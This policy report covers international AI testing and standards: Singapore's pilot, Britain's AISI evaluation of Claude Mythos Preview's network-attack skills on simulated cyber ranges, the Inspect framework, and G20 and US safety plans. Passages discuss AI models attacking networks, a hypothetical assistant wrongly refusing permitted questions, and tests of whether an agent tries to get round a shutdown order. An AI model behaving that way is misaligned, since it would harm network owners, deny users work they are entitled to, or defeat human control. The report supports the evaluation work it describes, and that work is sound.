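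The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a joint test in which American, British and Singaporean teams used both Singapore's testing software, Moonshot, and Britain's, Inspect. The teams recorded details such as how much randomness they allowed in a model's answers. When two laboratories get different results from the same model, such records help them find out whether the model or the method is responsible. Singapore has also helped to spread a British text, EN 303 645, by basing its labels for connected devices on it.

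### Has any developer changed a product?

It is hard to find one that did so because of these four programmes. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Toolkit* quotes praise from Singapore Airlines, Dell and the recruitment software company X0PA, but none mentions correcting a model. IMDA's case studies describe real precautions, but some predate the framework. GovTech, the government's technology agency, began its cautious release of coding agents in October 2025, three months before the framework came out. The framework may still spread such precautions to other organisations.

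Singapore's tests are still the most promising of the four countries' efforts, because they can find faults that engineers can fix. The sandbox could produce much better evidence if participants published results from before and after a repair. For example, if Changi Airport's assistant wrongly refused 12 per cent of a fixed set of questions before a repair and 4 per cent afterwards, the airport could show what the test had achieved.

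## The most capable AI models: British testing and the plan for G20 standards

Singapore's pilot tested finished applications, such as an airport's virtual assistant. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and often tests them before release. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, where Britain got both the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI safety. The institute took its current name in February 2025.

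Britain has no frontier developer of its own. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to an American company. The institute's testers are therefore much of what Britain can offer in talks between governments about these models, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham now wants the testers to help write international standards.

### The terms of access

AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the developers' goodwill. They consider the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but they think its access to models is under threat.

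Developers probably cooperate because they get free expert testing, and because customers and ministers are more likely to believe a government's results than a company's. A developer that expected embarrassing results would have less reason to cooperate, and could send its model late or not at all.

Taxpayers fund AISI, so it is more independent than the factory auditors in Gujarat, whom the factories paid. But it relies on developers for early access, which it needs almost as much as funding, and this gives it a reason to be tactful. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand to evaluate a model, and METR's staff inside Anthropic have continuous access, which a visiting tester lacks.

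### What AISI found in Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, on 7 April 2026. AISI had early access. It had also run the same kinds of cyber tests on models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with its predecessors, according to *That Mythos moment*, an account of the episode by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, called capture-the-flag, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". No model could complete the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

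A real attack involves many such steps in sequence, so AISI also built "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never finished.

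A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports the results:

| Range | Mythos Preview, April | Newer version, May |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Not completed | 3 of 10 attempts |

If the two versions were equally good at "The Last Ones", a gap of three or more successes would turn up by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons, because ten attempts is a small number. The result on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

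An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success can also try again, and five independent attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, defenders might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

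The results also depended on AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt on the ranges. Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens would probably have done better than AISI's testers.

### Who wanted the results

ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reports that the evaluation attracted interest from abroad. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in April that many countries were "extremely interested in working with us" to learn from AISI. She offered to work with other middle powers and promised that, at the institutes' next meeting in July, Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models. She added that this should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

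The offer appealed because governments such as Canada's and South Korea's have to decide how urgently their hospitals and banks need better defences, and before AISI's tests the main evidence about Mythos came from the company that made it.

The evaluation's effect on the model is much less clear. AISI directed its practical advice at potential victims, advising them to install security updates, control access, configure their systems properly and keep comprehensive logs. AISI mentions no resulting change by Anthropic in its published account. Anthropic decided that Mythos was too powerful for general release. AISI's early findings may have contributed to that decision, but there is no public evidence that they did.

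### Why these tests are hard to turn into a standard

A formal standard could not have kept up with Mythos. No model had solved the "Cooling Tower" range in April, but one had by the middle of May. ISO and IEC give their members 12 weeks to vote on whether to start a project, so a standard built around that range would have been out of date before members had agreed to draft it. AISI expects that ranges without defences will become too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and plans to build ones with monitoring and real-time response.

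If the exact tasks were published, developers could also train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. A high score in these tests is a warning rather than a mark of quality. A limit of, say, one success in ten attempts would therefore improve safety only if developers had to add safeguards to a model that exceeded it or delay its release.

The way testers run and report an evaluation changes more slowly. A standard could require them to state the token budget, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and whether anyone was defending the network. Readers could then tell whether a Japanese result and a British one were comparable, even if the tasks were secret.

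### Inspect, a standard without a ballot

Britain has been spreading such testing practices through software. In May 2024 AISI open-sourced Inspect, the program it uses to build and run evaluations. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model tackles them, and a "scorer" that marks the results.

For a hacking test, the dataset might be 50 small networks, each with a hidden flag. The solver gives the model a command line and a token budget. The scorer checks whether the text the model returns matches the flag. A tester in another country can run the same files on a different model, and Inspect records each run in a log that others can examine.

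Inspect has spread without anyone voting on it. Engineers adopt it because it saves them from writing their own program, and each new user makes it more useful to the next, since tests written for Inspect are easy to share. The PDF spread the same way before ISO adopted it, though it was developed by a company, Adobe, and Inspect by a government laboratory. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's tools. METR moved its tests to Inspect for estimates it published in January 2026, and a year earlier the American government's institute had adapted a public test of agent hijacking to run on it.

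Through Inspect, Britain influences the format of tests more than their content. The software can run a careless test as well as a good one, and it sets no limit on what a model may do. A large developer with its own testing software doesn't need it. Since the code is open, anyone who dislikes AISI's choices can also copy and modify it, so Britain keeps its position only by maintaining the best version. Even so, Britain's influence reached the American government without a treaty or a committee seat.

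### The network of institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in 10 other countries, often set up with British help. The institutes work together in a network that began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

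The new name leaves out "safety", as do the names of AISI and the American member, which has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since June 2025. The United States will still discuss measurement with its allies, so the change may have helped to keep it in the group. The change also narrows the group's job, since members can agree on how to measure a model's hacking skills without agreeing on what level of skill is too high.

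The network's joint tests mostly study how to test models. In the exercise that used both Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, the teams learned how much small differences in settings could affect the results. A later exercise, in 2025, covered agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading the work on cyber security. It aimed to find out how to test agents consistently rather than rank them. Consistency matters because if one institute stops an agent after 10 million tokens and another lets it run to 100 million, the second will probably judge the model more dangerous.

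Kristina Fort's 2024 paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* proposed that the institutes help develop formal standards. She argued that they combined technical expertise with a government's standing, and suggested three tracks: one for countries that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul, one that included both China and the United States, and one open to the whole world.

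Only the first track looks much like what happened next. The network is a group of like-minded members that does not include China, and there is no sign yet that its joint tests have become part of a published ISO or IEC standard. Their most likely route into one is ISO/IEC 42119-8, Singapore's project on testing generative AI, because Singapore took part in the joint tests and Britain holds both convenorships of the working group on testing. Until ISO or a similar body adopts the network's methods, they carry no weight under WTO rules.

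### From a UN speech to a "Manchester Compact"

Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and work towards a single set of global principles and standards. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), a Danish news report, quotes him as saying that these should give governments the transparency and access they need.

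He presented Britain as an "honest broker", as *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports. He argued that Britain is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU, works with China, India and Brazil, and sits on the UN Security Council. Hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI, as *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports.

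The day before, Norway and Finland had launched an initiative to secure international control over AI. More than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian report, notes that critics attacked Burnham for staying out. It also says he told the UN that Britain's G20 plan could include other countries' initiatives, such as Norway's. Staying out may have been tactical, since a broker who has signed one side's proposal has a harder time negotiating with the other. But it also meant that two groups of middle powers were separately asking for much the same thing in the same week.

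The plan became more specific on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before a committee of senior MPs. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good, and developers should keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

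AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Manchester summit is in November 2027 (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026). So far no other government is required to act. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) stresses that the compact has been proposed but not agreed.

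### Which guardrails could become standards

Incident reporting is the easiest of the four to write into a standard. The standard could define a serious incident, name who must be told and set a deadline. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill takes this approach to cyber attacks on essential services, with a 24-hour deadline. An inspector who later learned of an incident could check whether it was reported on time.

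A standard for independent checking could also be fairly exact if it specified how early the experts see a model, how long they have to test it and what they may publish. The British government would find such a standard awkward, because its own institute can't require any of these things. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law, although MPs are pressing for stronger oversight.

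One argument for waiting is that a British law no one else copied might lead developers to release their models later in Britain or share less with AISI. But Britain would have a stronger case for asking the G20 for independent checks if it already required them. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) finds the government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover, which may be another reason for the delay.

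Human control is the most important guardrail and the hardest to standardise, because engineers can't write a compliance test for something nobody knows how to do. In a letter of 29 November, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend. They added that no reliable evidence shows that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems (letter quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

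They could still standardise part of it. A laboratory can measure whether an agent stops when its operator orders it to, how long it takes and whether it tries to get round the order. Britain could start from the Chinese-led ISO/IEC TS 8200, which already has a vocabulary for this kind of control. Using some of that text in the first draft might help win Beijing's support.

The last guardrail, confidence that AI is a force for good, is a political aim. Part of it, keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals, could lead to tests of a model's safeguards, but the rest contains nothing an engineer could measure.

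### Can middle powers do this without Washington and Beijing?

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, is optimistic. It argues that middle powers increasingly realise they need to cooperate, and that Britain should help them. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, add that a country's industrial assets and its geopolitical leverage reinforce each other. On this view, AISI's expertise is worth more when combined with other countries' markets, and someone has to bring them together.

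The G20 can produce a text without the United States. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and China sent someone below its head of government, but the other members still adopted a declaration. *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder*, published by SAIIA, a South African foreign-policy institute, treats this as evidence of both the Global South's assertiveness and the fragility of consensus in the G20. A declaration on AI without the United States would be much less useful than one on development, because most leading AI developers are American.

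Chatham House has also published a case against the plan. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a research paper from March, argues that the political economy of AI makes international coordination close to impossible, because the United States and China put national advantage first and middle powers are falling further behind in AI capacity. It recommends that states and companies prepare for an AI-driven crisis so that they can push for coordination afterwards. By December, Chatham House was arguing in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain could lead on guardrails through the G20, but that it needed the support of the United States and China.

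Events in Britain slightly support the view that governments act after a shock. Burnham proposed the compact soon after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He said AI tools had probably enabled the attack, though investigators had not finished their work. The recent Budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. But the British government already wanted an agreement before the attack moved it to act, and the American and Chinese governments would presumably need a shock of their own.

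Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that joining an American framework also remains the default for middle powers where they have not built their own. Its example is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on secure AI supply chains, from minerals and chips to models. The initiative has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in June 2026 after France initially objected. That default gives middle powers a reason to build their own framework, but it also shows how hard they find it to agree on one.

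How much the two great powers matter depends on what a standard is for. Middle powers can agree on how to run and report tests without anyone's permission, and Americans will use a good British method, as they have with Inspect. Middle powers can also set conditions on what they buy. If Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea refused to buy a model for public services until a member of the network had tested it, a developer that wanted to sell to them would have to allow the test.

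But Burnham worries most about AI that improves itself without human direction, which would happen inside a developer's own computers, perhaps before anyone buys anything. According to Faisal, AISI told him that OpenAI had valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it pays its researchers, excluding their shares in the company. A purchasing rule in Ottawa doesn't cover a model that OpenAI uses only for its own research. The sceptics are right that someone with authority over the developer has to act on this risk, and for most leading developers that is the American government.

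### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, a week after rejecting a global scheme at the UN, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. To put the accord into practice, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Reuters reports that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also agreed to form internal safety teams.

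| Plan | Who is behind it | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Britain | Set four guardrails, with standards drafted by AISI | Proposal, for a summit in November 2027 |
| Norwegian-Finnish initiative | More than 20 countries | Secure international control over AI | Launched in September 2026 |
| White House accord | The US government and leading companies | Bring in safety teams, outside auditors and minimum internal controls | First deadlines within two months |

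The accord is voluntary, like Britain's arrangements with developers, and a company that missed a deadline would not necessarily break any law. But the American government can pass laws governing these companies, buys from them and can put pressure on them in other ways, so they have stronger reasons to keep a promise to it than to the British government.

If the companies keep to the accord's timetable, they will have auditors, contracts and a set of minimum controls about nine months before leaders meet in Manchester. They could then tell the G20 that they already have independent checks and don't need a second set. Britain would be asking them to change a working system, which is usually harder than supplying the first one.

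Britain could try to build on the accord instead of competing with it. Standards for internal controls are likely to resemble a management-system standard, so an auditor could confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing its models' hacking skills without learning whether the tests are any good. AISI has worked on that question for three years. If the auditors used its methods, British practice would enter the American system without Trump having to accept a global scheme.

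The timing is tight for that as well, because the auditors will need methods in early 2027. AISI's draft standards will help them most by including testing procedures and reporting rules they can apply immediately. A draft that mainly restated the four guardrails would suit the diplomats in Miami better, but the auditors would have to find their methods elsewhere.
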